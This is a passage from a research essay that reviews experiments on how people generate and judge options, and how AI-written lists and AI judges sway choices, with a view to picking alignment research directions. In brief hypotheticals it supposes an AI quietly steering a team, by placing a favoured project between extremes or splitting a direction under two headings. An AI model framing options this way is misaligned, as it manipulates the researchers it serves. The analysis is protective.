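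Forgetting an objective can affect both which projects a research team lists and how it judges them. Suppose a team wants other laboratories to be able to check its findings but forgets this while planning. It is less likely to list projects that use openly available models, and if an AI adds one to the list, the team will not give it credit for being easier to check.

### Judging what a list leaves out

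After the parking experiment with payments, the researchers asked participants how many actions they had failed to think of, and how many of those were good. The groups' median answers were 4.5 to 6 missing actions, of which 2.5 to 3 were good, but a typical list was missing more than 20 good actions. Participants may have meant something stricter by "good" than a score of 45. But even among just the ten best actions, the typical participant in the first experiment missed nearly nine, about three times the number of good actions that participants thought they had missed. Participants knew their lists were incomplete but underestimated how much was missing. Gettys compared the problem to high blood pressure, which patients do not feel.

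These participants were judging their own lists, whereas a team that receives an AI's list has to judge how complete someone else's list is. The experiments closest to that situation use fault trees, diagrams that engineers draw to organise the ways something can go wrong. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. Each tree had four to eight branches, including one for all other problems, and participants estimated how likely each branch was to be the cause.

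Suppose that people who see a full tree would blame the battery 30% of the time and "all other problems" 10% of the time. If researchers delete the battery branch, "all other problems" should rise to 40%, because it now includes dead batteries. Participants' estimates did not adjust this way, and *Fault Trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but presenting one branch as two raised its perceived importance. An AI that described one research direction under two headings and a rival direction under one might therefore make the first seem more important without writing anything false.

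This insensitivity has several possible explanations, and some do not involve a mistake. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three. The first is availability, meaning that people underrate the deleted causes because they cannot easily think of them. The second is ambiguity. People may be unsure where a cause belongs and count a dead battery, for example, under the ignition system. The third is credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the main causes, in which case they can reasonably think that little is missing. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and separately recorded which causes people could think of.

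These explanations call for different remedies. If availability is the problem, a team should try to name missing projects before it accepts a list. If credibility is the problem, the team needs to know how the AI compiled the list. An experiment by Gettys's group supports availability as at least part of the answer. Participants overestimated the probability that the true explanation was among those listed. They did so less when the researchers asked them to name unlisted explanations, and also when a computer showed them some. Neither step gave participants new evidence about which explanation was true, so neither would have affected someone who had already taken the unlisted explanations into account.

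A follow-up study compared lists that the experimenter supplied with lists that participants wrote themselves. Participants were overconfident about both, but more so about their own, possibly because they had used up their ideas writing the list and could not imagine what was missing. This suggests that a team is at least as likely to overrate a list it wrote as one it was given. But the supplied lists came from psychologists running a laboratory task, and researchers may trust an AI's list much more if they believe the AI has searched the whole literature.

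Expertise helped little. Thomas Mehle, a member of Gettys's group, asked mechanics from the university's motor pool and undergraduates who knew something about cars to think aloud about what might be wrong with a malfunctioning car. The mechanics named 3.36 possible causes per problem and the undergraduates 3.43. The pooled answers contained 17.8 causes per problem, and Mehle estimated with a mathematical model that about 21.5 were logically possible. Participants also estimated how likely their causes were. Their estimates implied a total probability of 5.04 for the pooled list, although the probabilities of rival explanations can add up to at most 1. Both groups had greatly overestimated how complete their short lists were.

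### When the first few ideas are enough

A short list of options can be a good one. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, argue that the mind efficiently picks out the few actions that people consider. In their model, actions come to mind according to how good they have generally been in the past, and the person then compares these few by how well each suits the present situation.

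They illustrated the benefit with a simulation in which an agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Carrying out an action takes 25 units, working out its value in the present situation takes 1, and recalling its general value takes no time. The agent could evaluate all 1,000 actions and carry out the best one once, or act 41 times without evaluating any. Unless general value and present value matched perfectly, the agent earned the most by considering between 2 and 12 actions.

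People behave much as the model predicts. In one experiment, 185 participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner and then reported every food that had crossed their minds. Two-thirds of these foods scored above the midpoint for how much the person liked them in general, but only 49% scored above it for how well they suited the restrictions. Of the foods people chose, 85% suited the restrictions. Participants drew their options largely from their usual favourites, but judged them by the situation.

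A second set of experiments removed any link between past and present value. Participants first learned how many points each month of the year was worth, which the researchers had assigned at random. Then they had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, so the best answer was May. The researchers told them that the points were irrelevant to this task. Months that had been worth more points were still somewhat more likely to come to mind. Among the months that came to mind, people chose based on the third letter, and the old points value had no clear effect.

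Morris and colleagues also cite earlier work, including a 2003 study by Johnson and Raab, as showing that people generate good options. Research on the order in which people list options has found that their first ideas tend to be among their best. Some of the Oklahoma results are consistent with this. The parking idea that most participants listed was the second best in the whole tree. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) describes a task in which only 19.9% of participants thought of all three explanations that the researchers considered most plausible, but 92% thought of at least one, which is enough if a person needs only one good option.

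How much a team loses by considering only a short list depends on how well past value predicts present value. Suppose there are 100 possible projects, and past and present value each follow a standard normal distribution. The team lists the five projects of the kind that has served it best, then judges those five perfectly. If past and present value have a correlation of 0.9, the project it picks is worth about 2.5 on average, almost exactly as much as the best of all 100. If the correlation is 0.25, the pick is worth about 1.6, which is more than the 1.16 the team would get from five projects chosen at random but over a third less than the best of all 100.

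### Which results carry over to research

Alignment researchers differ from the typical participant in these experiments, and the graduate students in one study by Gettys's group listed options extremely well. When asked how the university could recruit and retain better graduate students in experimental psychology, they produced three to four times as many actions as undergraduates typically did on the other problems. Their actions were also better, and their scores came close to the estimated optimum. They also did well on the problem about the penniless friend, where they had no special expertise. They found 5.0 of its six limbs on average, compared with 3.2 for undergraduates, and only four undergraduates did better than the weakest graduate student.

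Gettys attributed this to divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. The graduate students scored nearly twice as high as the undergraduates on a test that asks for unusual uses of household objects, and test scores correlated with performance on the problem at between 0.4 and 0.5. Selection for graduate school, which the mechanics had not gone through, might favour this ability. The graduate students may also have tried harder, since they were probably in the researchers' own department. Either way, a group of research scientists might miss far fewer good options than the undergraduates did.

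Unlike most participants, researchers can read the literature, talk to colleagues and add to a list over months. The internship students and the Seagate executives had some of these advantages and still missed about half or more of their objectives. But they were listing objectives, and no experiment here measured how complete a list of research projects is after that kind of preparation.

Morris and colleagues' results suggest that a short list from memory should work well when a problem resembles ones a team has solved before, such as making a familiar training method somewhat more efficient, because past success is then a good guide. Much of alignment research is less familiar. Experience with one generation of models may mislead a team about the next, and the first ideas that come to mind will often be whatever worked on an earlier problem. In the simulations, considering every option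 became more practical when acting took a long time and there were few options. A team that will spend a year on its choice can reasonably look well beyond its first five ideas, although research problems seldom come with a small, fixed set of options.

In the laboratory, the researchers pooled everyone's answers, so they could tell participants how much they had missed. A team choosing research has no such pool, but it can get a rough idea by having people write lists separately and counting the overlap. For example, two researchers might each list ten projects, with two projects appearing on both lists. If every possible project were equally likely to occur to each of them, the first researcher's ten projects would make up about a fifth of all the possibilities, because they include a fifth of the second researcher's list. That would mean there are about 50 possible projects, of which the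 two have listed 18. Some ideas occur to almost everyone, as the high-rise car park did, which increases the overlap, so the true number of unlisted projects is probably larger. Two lists from the same AI model are likely to overlap even more, so comparing them could make a team think that very little is missing.

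## Experiments in which AI judges options that people listed

An AI that only judges can choose only among the options people have listed, but it can still sway people strongly, as a field experiment with MIT Solve shows. MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for projects that use technology to tackle social problems. Its staff first reject about half the entries, and outside judges then pick finalists from the rest. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied the first stage in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, using verdicts from OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

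### The MIT Solve experiment

The researchers drew 48 ideas at random from the 531 entries to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. They recruited 72 experts from among MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates, and 156 community screeners, who were students and recent graduates.

An idea had to meet five criteria to pass. MIT Solve's regular screeners regard three of them as objective: whether the idea has reached the prototype stage, whether it addresses the challenge question, and whether it depends on technology. They regard the other two as subjective: whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether the idea is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

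GPT-4 estimated how likely each idea was to meet each criterion. The organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, so the researchers treated any estimate below 75% as a recommendation to reject. GPT-4 passed 20 ideas and rejected 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI verdicts, the AI's verdict on each criterion, or each verdict with a written reason. A timer was set to two and a half minutes per idea. Everyone could also open an AI-written summary of the idea, so the experiment measures the effect of verdicts and reasons, not of AI help in general. The 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions.

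Screeners passed 68% of the ideas when they saw no AI verdicts, 62% when they saw verdicts, and 57% when they saw verdicts with reasons. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the AI's verdict. Screeners in the first column never saw the verdict, so their figures show how often people would have agreed with the AI anyway.

| AI's verdict | No AI verdict shown | Verdict shown | Verdict and reasons shown |
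|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Written reasons made no detectable difference when the AI passed an idea or rejected it on an objective criterion. On subjective criteria, which were the hardest for people to check, reasons raised agreement by another 12 percentage points. Lane and colleagues stress that these reasons were plausible text that fitted the verdict, and did not reveal how the model had reached it.

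MIT Solve normally has two people screen each idea, but a second screener is a weak safeguard if both see the same AI verdict. If all ideas that the AI rejects on a subjective criterion have the same chance of passing, and the two screeners decide independently, both will pass such an idea 58% of the time without seeing AI verdicts. This falls to 20% when they see the AI's verdicts and reasons.

Experts were about as easy to sway as community screeners, except when the AI recommended passing an idea and gave reasons. In that case, community screeners became 16 points more likely to pass the idea, while experts' decisions hardly changed.

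Lane and colleagues also suggest that people who engage more closely with an idea scrutinise the AI more. They found that the AI's objective rejections, when given with reasons, had less effect on screeners who clicked more in the application. But clicks are a rough measure of attention, and people who click a lot may differ in other ways. Even among screeners who saw reasons, those who clicked more passed slightly fewer of the ideas that the AI had rejected, so the data do not show that attentive screeners overruled the AI more often.

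The AI's verdicts improved the screening somewhat, judging by scores that MIT Solve's judges gave the same ideas separately. Without AI verdicts, the ideas that screeners passed scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than those they rejected. The gap was 0.37 points with verdicts and 0.31 with verdicts and reasons. These differences are small, since the researchers' statistical models explained only 4% to 10% of the variation in the judges' scores. The scores are also opinions and don't measure how the projects turned out.

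Lane, Boussioux and colleagues later reported, in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, that the AI's reasons made people follow its verdicts more without improving their choices, and may have led them to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. A research team that wants to keep considering unusual directions might do better to ask an AI for verdicts without reasons.

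The AI could sway the screeners only on the 48 ideas that applicants had submitted. An idea that fails screening never reaches the outside judges, but MIT Solve has every rejected application on file, and its staff could reread a sample to check whether the AI had led screeners to reject good ideas. This check isn't possible for ideas that an AI left off a list it wrote itself.

### AI judges and the novelty of research questions

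The MIT Solve experiment concerned health projects and used an AI judge from early 2024. More recent work tests newer models on research ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) examines whether AI judges can recognise a novel research question. A research question specifies what to study but not the method.

They collected 746 computer science papers from 2025 and early 2026, all among the most cited in their subfields, and used language models to reconstruct the questions that each paper answered. People checked 50 of these reconstructions against the papers and accepted all of them. Six language models then received the earlier work that had inspired each paper and wrote five questions of their own. Two of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also acted as judges and scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality,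 non-obviousness, and how well it addressed a gap in the literature.

The judges rated the AI-written questions highly, and GPT-5.5 did best of the six models. Its best question in each set of five averaged 2.79 for originality and 2.08 for non-obviousness, while the papers' questions averaged 2.03 and 1.55.

The judging format also affected the results. When the judges scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the paper's in 27% of cases, and 59% were ties. When they scored the paper's question and the five AI questions together, the AI's share of wins rose to 49%, almost entirely because ties fell to 37%.

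These win rates make the AI look better than it is, because the best of its five questions competes against a single question from a paper. If a judge scored all six questions at random and never gave a tie, one of the AI's questions would rank first 83% of the time. A comparison with human experts is more informative. Two experts looked at 50 cases and decided which question was less obvious, without knowing which came from a paper.

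| Who judged | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Chose the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but with the AI judges in only 22% to 40%. Much of this difference comes from how often each group favoured the papers' questions. Two people who favoured them as often as these experts did would agree about half the time by chance, and agreement between experts and AI judges was within a few percentage points of the level expected by chance. The study therefore mainly shows that the experts leaned towards one source and the AI judges towards the other. It provides less evidence on whether either could tell good questions from bad ones within the same source.

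The AI judges may have rewarded questions that imitated the form of a research gap. The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions did this but were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. The judges cannot simply have preferred an AI's wording to a person's, because a language model also wrote the reconstructed versions of the papers' questions.

Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the AI judges specifically which of the two questions stayed closer to its sources. The judges now found the paper's question broader in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases. These answers matched the first expert's choices in 72% and 76% of cases, which Sinhahajari and colleagues treat as evidence that narrowness explains much of what experts dislike. But a rule that always picked the paper's question would have matched that expert in 78% of cases. Asking about narrowness reversed the judges' general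 leaning, but the results don't show that the judges could match the experts' choices case by case.

A looser prompt led Gemini 3.1 Pro to write broader questions. The experts had complained about narrowness, but the Gemini judge gave the broader questions a lower score for non-obviousness, 1.46 instead of 1.81. In 50 new cases, the experts still preferred the papers' questions, 62% and 56% of the time. The Gemini judge chose the AI's question in 50% of cases and the paper's in 22%, while DeepSeek chose each almost equally often.

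The evidence is limited because two experts judged 50 pairs on one quality at a time, and the human questions were those behind highly cited papers. The result might differ if the AI's questions were compared with the ordinary ideas a team writes down in an afternoon.

### Ideation Arena

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger panel to measure how well AI judges predict experts' choices between research proposals. AI systems wrote all the proposals, so the study cannot show whether judges favour AI ideas over human ones.

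Each system received the titles and abstracts of the works that a published paper had cited, and proposed a new method based on them. A panel of 105 computer science researchers, from doctoral students to faculty, then made more than 6,000 comparisons between pairs of proposals without knowing which system had written which. They judged overall quality by choosing the idea they would rather invest time and resources in.

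Fourteen language models then judged the same pairs. The table compares their results with the agreement between experts. It also shows how often experts and AI judges chose the longer proposal when the two systems had similar ratings.

| Criterion | Two experts agree | AI judges match experts (lowest to highest) | Experts choose the longer proposal | AI judges choose the longer proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
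| Overall quality | 56.8% | 59.5–72.6% | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Novelty | 54.4% | 60.0–68.5% | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| Feasibility | 53.8% | 54.9–64.6% | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Significance | 56.5% | 56.3–65.7% | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 55.9% | 58.8–69.3% | 58.7% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score between 50% and 52%. If the experts' preferences are correct, a judge that picks the better of two projects 65% of the time makes errors about twice as large as the real differences between projects (*s* ≈ 2 in the earlier noise calculation).

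Chen and colleagues conclude that AI judges cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences. But the experts often disagreed, which limits how well any judge could do. If two experts agree 56.8% of the time and never declare a tie, a judge that always chose the majority view would match a single expert at most about 68% of the time. Most AI judges scored between 62% and 69% on overall quality, which is close to that limit. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above it, so the limit and the scores are not strictly comparable. The 56.8% figure covers only the 3,888 comparisons that at least two experts made.

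The paper describes the experts' agreement as meaningful consensus, based partly on a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The raw percentages suggest weaker agreement. For a research team, a colleague's opinion of an untested proposal may therefore be nearly as unreliable as a model's.

Both the AI judges and the experts modestly favoured longer proposals. The AI judges favoured length more than the experts did on novelty and significance, and less on feasibility. Favouring length can be reasonable, because a longer proposal may contain a more complete plan. The experts' favourite systems supplied formulas, algorithms and experimental designs, while the weakest wrote something closer to an abstract. When the researchers adjusted for length, the ranking of the systems stayed broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.84 on overall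 quality.

The order of the two proposals also affected some judges. Chen and colleagues reran 500 comparisons with the proposals in the opposite order, using 11 of the models. Ten of the models gave the same overall verdict between 71% and 93% of the time, but GPT-4o, the oldest of the 11, did so only 45% of the time.

### Checking an AI judge

A team that wrote its own list can rank it before looking at the AI's ranking, then compare the two. Several of MIT Solve's screeners asked for an arrangement like this in interviews. Ranking first avoids the anchoring that Donahue and colleagues found harmful.

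A few disagreements with the AI's ranking prove little, because researchers also disagree with each other. Ten projects make 45 pairs, and two researchers who disagreed as often as the Ideation Arena experts would order about 19 of those pairs differently. It matters more whether the disagreements follow a pattern. If the AI keeps placing long proposals above short ones, the team can cut them all to the same length and ask again. The team can also reverse the order of the list and discard any preference that changes.

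A bias towards AI-written projects would matter more, because it would weaken the separation between listing and judging. Suppose a list holds five projects from people and five from a model, equally good on average. An AI judge ranks them perfectly except that it overrates every AI-written project by one standard deviation. A project from a person then comes first only 14% of the time, instead of 50%. If the team reads only the top few, it will see mostly the model's ideas, much as if the model had written the whole list.

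Adding people's projects to an AI's list protects a team with sound judgement, but it does less good if an AI makes the shortlist. The AI judges in Sinhahajari and colleagues' study favoured AI-written questions more strongly when they scored both kinds together. A team can avoid this by having the AI rank each group separately, and then comparing the top projects from both groups without the AI.

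## Experiments in which AI writes the options and people choose

When an AI ranks a team's projects, people can still see all of them, so researchers can measure the AI's influence by comparing people's choices with and without the ranking. If the AI proposes the projects, researchers also need to know what people would have listed by themselves and what a good list would have contained. Experiments on advertisements, investments, business plans, posters and policy objectives each provide part of this information, but none asked anyone to choose a direction for alignment research.

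The main results also come from AI models released before 2025, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they are poor evidence of how good an AI-written list would be today. They are more useful for what they show about people, such as how closely people follow a draft and how much they keep searching once they have a suggestion.

### Drafts and comments

In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and non-experts to write advertising copy. Some worked without AI, some used a language model as a ghostwriter that drafted the copy, and some used it as a sounding board that commented on copy they had written. Chen and Chan measured quality by how many clicks the ads received on major social media platforms, rather than by a panel's opinion.

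The sounding board improved non-experts' ads and closed their gap with experts. The ghostwriter had no significant benefit and made the experts' ads worse. Textual analyses in *Large Language Model in Creative Work* suggest anchoring, in which the final text stays close to the first draft. According to *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), a later paper on how people work with generative AI, the drafts led experts towards generic copy.

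The experts' loss is surprising given Romer and Rosenthal's model, in which a chooser with sound judgment can refuse a bad proposal and be no worse off. The experts had a good fallback in the ad they would have written alone. If they were free to discard the draft, either they overrated it or reading it made it harder to come up with their own ideas. Being able to refuse the draft would not help if reading it had already had that effect. But the ghostwriter had the main role in writing the ad, and a team that receives an AI's list of projects might find it easier to set the list aside.

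The comments influenced people too. Non-experts who used the sounding board wrote copy closer in meaning to the experts' copy. This is an improvement if experts know what makes a good ad. In research it could have a downside, because a field benefits from idea diversity, meaning that its ideas spread over many problems and approaches. Comments that steer newcomers towards what experienced people already do might improve each proposal while making the proposals more alike. Clicks on individual ads would not measure this effect.

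Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, made a similar comparison with investment decisions. Their 21 participants, 18 of whom had experience with exchange-traded funds, managed a portfolio for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old. They could choose from 31 funds and traded in three rounds, set two years apart. The first round had no AI. In one of the other two, GPT-4o recommended funds to add or remove, and in the other it commented on a plan the participant had written. The order of these two rounds was random. For the comments, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to point out blind spots without suggesting specific funds, although it occasionally mentioned some.

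| | No AI (always the first round) | AI recommends funds | AI comments on the person's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds the person opened for details, out of 31 | 28.9 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Minutes spent | 18.0 | 8.6 | 17.5 |
| Felt well informed | 57% | 71% | 71% |
| Felt confident in the decision | 62% | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the outcome | Not comparable | 43% | 67% |

The first round is not a fair baseline because participants were still getting to know the funds. In the two AI rounds, participants who received recommendations opened about a third fewer funds and felt more confident than those who wrote plans. They also took about half as long, but nearly all of that difference was the 8.4 minutes the others spent writing their plans. Writing a plan first may therefore explain much of why those participants opened more funds, regardless of the AI's comments.

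In the round with recommendations, the AI had suggested 45% of the trades participants made. In the round with comments, 23% of trades differed from the participant's written plan. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the recommendations had about twice as much influence. The 45% includes any trades that participants would have made without the suggestion. The 23% counts changes from what people intended before the AI responded, though participants may have made some of those changes on their own.

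Neither kind of help clearly produced better portfolios. Participants added slightly more countries after comments (3.0 on average) than after recommendations (2.3), while recommendations led to a slightly more even spread across sectors. Results varied widely between participants, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no statistical tests because they considered the study exploratory. Participants more often reported new insights from the recommendations (67%) than from the comments (52%), which is a reason to have AI propose options as well as criticise them.

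### Business plans by entrepreneurs and by GPT-3.5

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) compared language models with entrepreneurs as writers of plans and with investors as judges. For the first comparison, they randomly chose ten applications to a European start-up accelerator, five accepted and five rejected. GPT-3.5 received each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the rest of the plan, covering the solution, the market and how to reach customers. The researchers also used a model to correct the grammar and spelling in the entrepreneurs' plans, so that these errors wouldn't affect the result.

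They recruited 250 people in the United States with an average of five years' investment experience. Each person rated ten plans and saw either the entrepreneur's or GPT-3.5's version of each, without knowing who had written it. The table shows how much higher or lower the evaluators rated GPT-3.5's versions than the entrepreneurs'. The last column combines two of the study's regression estimates.

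| Measure | All ten plans | Plans the accelerator had rejected | Plans the accelerator had accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, in standard deviations | +0.14 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Evaluators who would accept the start-up | +5 points | +7 points | +3 points |
| Evaluators who wanted an introduction | +3 points | +8 points | −2 points |
| Likelihood of investing, from 0 to 100 | +2.6 | +5.9 | −0.8 |

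The evaluators rated the entrepreneurs' accepted plans 0.55 standard deviations above their rejected ones. GPT-3.5's versions of the rejected plans closed about half of this gap, but its versions of the accepted plans were no better than the originals. So a programme that supports many start-ups would benefit, but a funder looking for the single best plan would gain little.

GPT-3.5 always started from a problem that a person had chosen and described. This is like people picking a research direction and the AI designing a project within it. An accepted applicant's description of the problem may already have contained much of what made the plan good, so the result does not show that GPT-3.5 could have found ten problems of the same quality. Ten problems is also a small sample to generalise from.

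For the second comparison, Csaszar and colleagues collected 731 plans from a business school's start-up competition and used the 138 that described the business fully in text. Three to five investors had scored each plan. A language model scored the same plans three times with the investors' rubric, and the researchers averaged the results. The model's overall scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' average scores. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the model would put two randomly chosen plans in the same order as the investors about 67% of the time, which is close to how often the AI judges in Ideation Arena matched the experts.

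The model's scores correlated most with the investors' for financial plans (0.57) and least for innovativeness (0.21). This is worrying for research, because a project's familiar features are easier to check than its novelty. As in the MIT Solve experiment, the benchmark was people's opinions of written proposals, so a low correlation could also mean that investors disagree about what is innovative.

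These two comparisons do not show whether writing or judging gave the AI more influence. The first measured how evaluators rated GPT-3.5's plans, and the second measured whether a model agreed with investors who never saw its scores. Neither involved a person choosing from a list that an AI had written.

### Choosing from a varied list

When an AI offers a wide range of options, people may still keep picking from the middle. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, studied this with posters, because image generators often show users several variations in a grid. Despite the paper's title, they made the posters by hand rather than with an AI model, so that they could control how much the posters differed.

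The 50 participants were between 18 and 35 years old, and 60% had some design training. For each of eight themes, Chen and Jiao arranged posters on a scale from very plain (−3) to very busy (+3), then made two sets of eight posters. The varied set covered the whole scale, with two similar posters in the middle, and the other stayed within one step of the middle. Participants chose the poster they liked most from each set. In a separate task, they chose the poster that best represented the set.

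| Task | Chose a middle poster from the varied set | Chose a middle poster from the similar set |
|---|---|---|
| Poster they liked most | 56% | 34% |
| Poster that best represented the set | 66% | 38% |

Chen and Jiao counted two of the eight posters as middle ones, so choosing at random would give 25%. They suggest that people automatically form an average impression of a group of images and then tend to choose images close to it. People gave similar reasons for choosing middle posters as for choosing others, which Chen and Jiao take as a sign that people were unaware of the effect. They acknowledge that people may instead avoid extremes or prefer a compromise.

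Participants may also have liked moderately busy posters whatever was shown beside them. Someone with this taste would choose from the middle of the varied sets. In the similar sets, all the posters were moderately busy, so their choices would be spread more evenly. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another. The similar sets also repeated middle designs, which filled four of the eight places, so 25% is a doubtful baseline for those sets.

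If people do prefer the moderate options on a list, whoever writes the list can exploit this. An AI that favoured a 70-day project could list it between a 40-day project and a 100-day one, so that 70 days looked moderate. People might also rarely choose the unusual projects that an honest AI offered, and much of the benefit of a varied list would be lost. But these participants were following their intuition about posters, as instructed, whereas a research team can compare projects for weeks.

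Seeing an AI's options may also affect what people add to the list. Chen and Jiao cite a 2024 study by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, which found that seeing AI-generated images while developing ideas increased design fixation, the tendency to stick closely to an example, and reduced divergent thinking. Similarly, in Gettys's experiment, an early suggestion of "bakery" or "dump" changed the rest of people's lists. People may therefore add more varied ideas if they are asked before they read an AI's list than if they are asked afterward.

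### What an AI's list of objectives leaves out

Finding what is missing from an AI's list requires a good list to compare it with. *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, by Simon and Siebert, uses the carefully constructed sets of objectives that decision analysts had already published for six decisions. These included how to evacuate large buildings, what an organisation should spend on cybersecurity, and which early-stage drugs a company should develop. Like Bond and colleagues, Simon and Siebert studied objectives rather than courses of action.

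The researchers asked GPT-4o mini for objectives twice per decision, once with a simple request and once with detailed instructions on what makes a good set of objectives. They then scored each of the 12 lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties. At least one author of each original paper reviewed the scores. The scorers knew that AI had written all the lists.

The individual objectives were mostly sound. The median score was 5 for whether the decision could affect an objective and 6.25 for how understandable the objectives were. The lists as a whole scored much lower, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. Most had 20 objectives but left out important ones. Both lists for evacuating buildings left out the risks to emergency responders and the effects on friends and relatives, and both lists for automated driving systems left out speed and comfort.

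Much of the length came from what decision analysts call means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. Minimising an automated car's response time, for instance, matters because it makes the car safer. GPT-4o mini kept including means objectives even when the detailed instructions excluded them. A reader may take 20 objectives as a sign that the AI has covered everything, even though several of them repeat the same concern.

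More detailed instructions helped little, raising 15 of the 54 scores and lowering six. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert then gave the AI step-by-step advice on how to think of objectives, criticised its first list and asked for a revision. The table compares the results with those from the detailed instructions alone.

| Property | Cybersecurity, detailed instructions | Cybersecurity, both techniques added | Drug development, detailed instructions | Drug development, both techniques added |
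|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only essential objectives | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Avoids redundancy | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Is concise | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Is complete | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Both final lists had only six objectives. The techniques mainly made the lists tidier, while completeness rose by one point for cybersecurity and fell by half a point for drug development. A person can also shorten a long list by deleting repeated entries, but has to know what is missing to fill a gap. Specialists in decision analysis provided the criticism in this test, and Simon and Siebert note that a layperson could not easily do so.

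The completeness scores use a demanding standard, since few people could match objectives that experts developed for publication. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the original paper on evacuating buildings, told Simon and Siebert that both AI lists were "better than most individuals could create", although he would not use either for a serious analysis. That is one expert's impression, and the study did not compare the AI with ordinary people, who might have missed as much or more, as the business students in Bond and colleagues' experiments did.

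GPT-4o mini came closest to a complete list of objectives for energy decisions in the US Department of Defense, scoring 6 with the simple request and 5.5 with the detailed one. Simon and Siebert suggest this was because the experts had taken their objectives from public documents, which the model had probably seen too. By the same reasoning, an AI asked for alignment research directions might do well at listing published ones and worse at listing ideas that exist mainly in conversations or unpublished notes.

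Simon and Siebert also ran some of their prompts on other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. The main findings broadly held, though Gemini wrote shorter lists. Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm objectives before they consult an AI, so that its suggestions don't anchor them, and then merge the two lists by hand.

### Whether people look beyond the list

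People can correct a poor AI list by adding options, refusing the whole list or noticing that something is missing. The studies differ in how free people were to do this.

| Study | Could people add options? | Could people refuse all the options? | What does it show about noticing gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csaszar and colleagues | No, evaluators rated the plans they received | Yes, by rejecting each plan | Nothing, because evaluators did not assess the set as a whole |
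| Reicherts and colleagues | Yes, from the 31 funds on the platform | Yes, by ignoring the recommendations | Only how many funds people opened |
| Chen and Jiao | No | No, they had to pick one of eight posters | Nothing |
| Simon and Siebert | Nobody chose from the lists | Nobody chose from the lists | The researchers found gaps by comparing the lists with experts' work |

Chen and Chan's ad clicks don't help with these points either, because they measure the finished ad. An expert might have noticed what was wrong with the ghostwriter's draft and still written a worse ad after reading it.

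Only the investment study reports how many options people chose that the AI had not suggested. After seeing the AI's recommendations, participants made about six trades on average, slightly more than half of which the AI had not suggested. People were therefore willing to go beyond the recommendations, but they only had to remember or find a fund, since all 31 stayed on the screen and participants had opened nearly all of them in the first round. A research team, by contrast, would have to think of a project that might appear nowhere in its materials. The averages also do not show how many participants ignored every recommendation, or whether those who followed them noticed any good funds that the AI had left out.

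None of these studies measured whether people notice a missing option in an AI-written list, so the best evidence is still the fault-tree experiments, in which people barely reacted when researchers deleted whole branches. Researchers could repeat that test with research projects by asking a model for ten, having experts identify the strongest, and giving some teams all ten and others the remaining nine. If the teams with nine rarely added the missing project and felt as sure as the other teams that their list was complete, the AI's omission would have changed their choice without their knowing. A simpler version could use Simon and Siebert's lists of objectives, since the researchers already know that the evacuation lists omit the risks to emergency responders.

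## Comparisons of AI and human research ideas

A team that uses an AI-written list of research options needs to know what such lists tend to leave out, because people rarely notice what is missing from a list. The most direct test would be to ask a group of researchers and an AI for options on the same problem and compare the two lists. Researchers have mostly compared AI ideas with published papers instead, because papers are plentiful and record what scientists went on to do. Three large comparisons from 2026 all found that AI ideas differ from published ones, but not in the same ways.

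### Measuring how varied a set of ideas is

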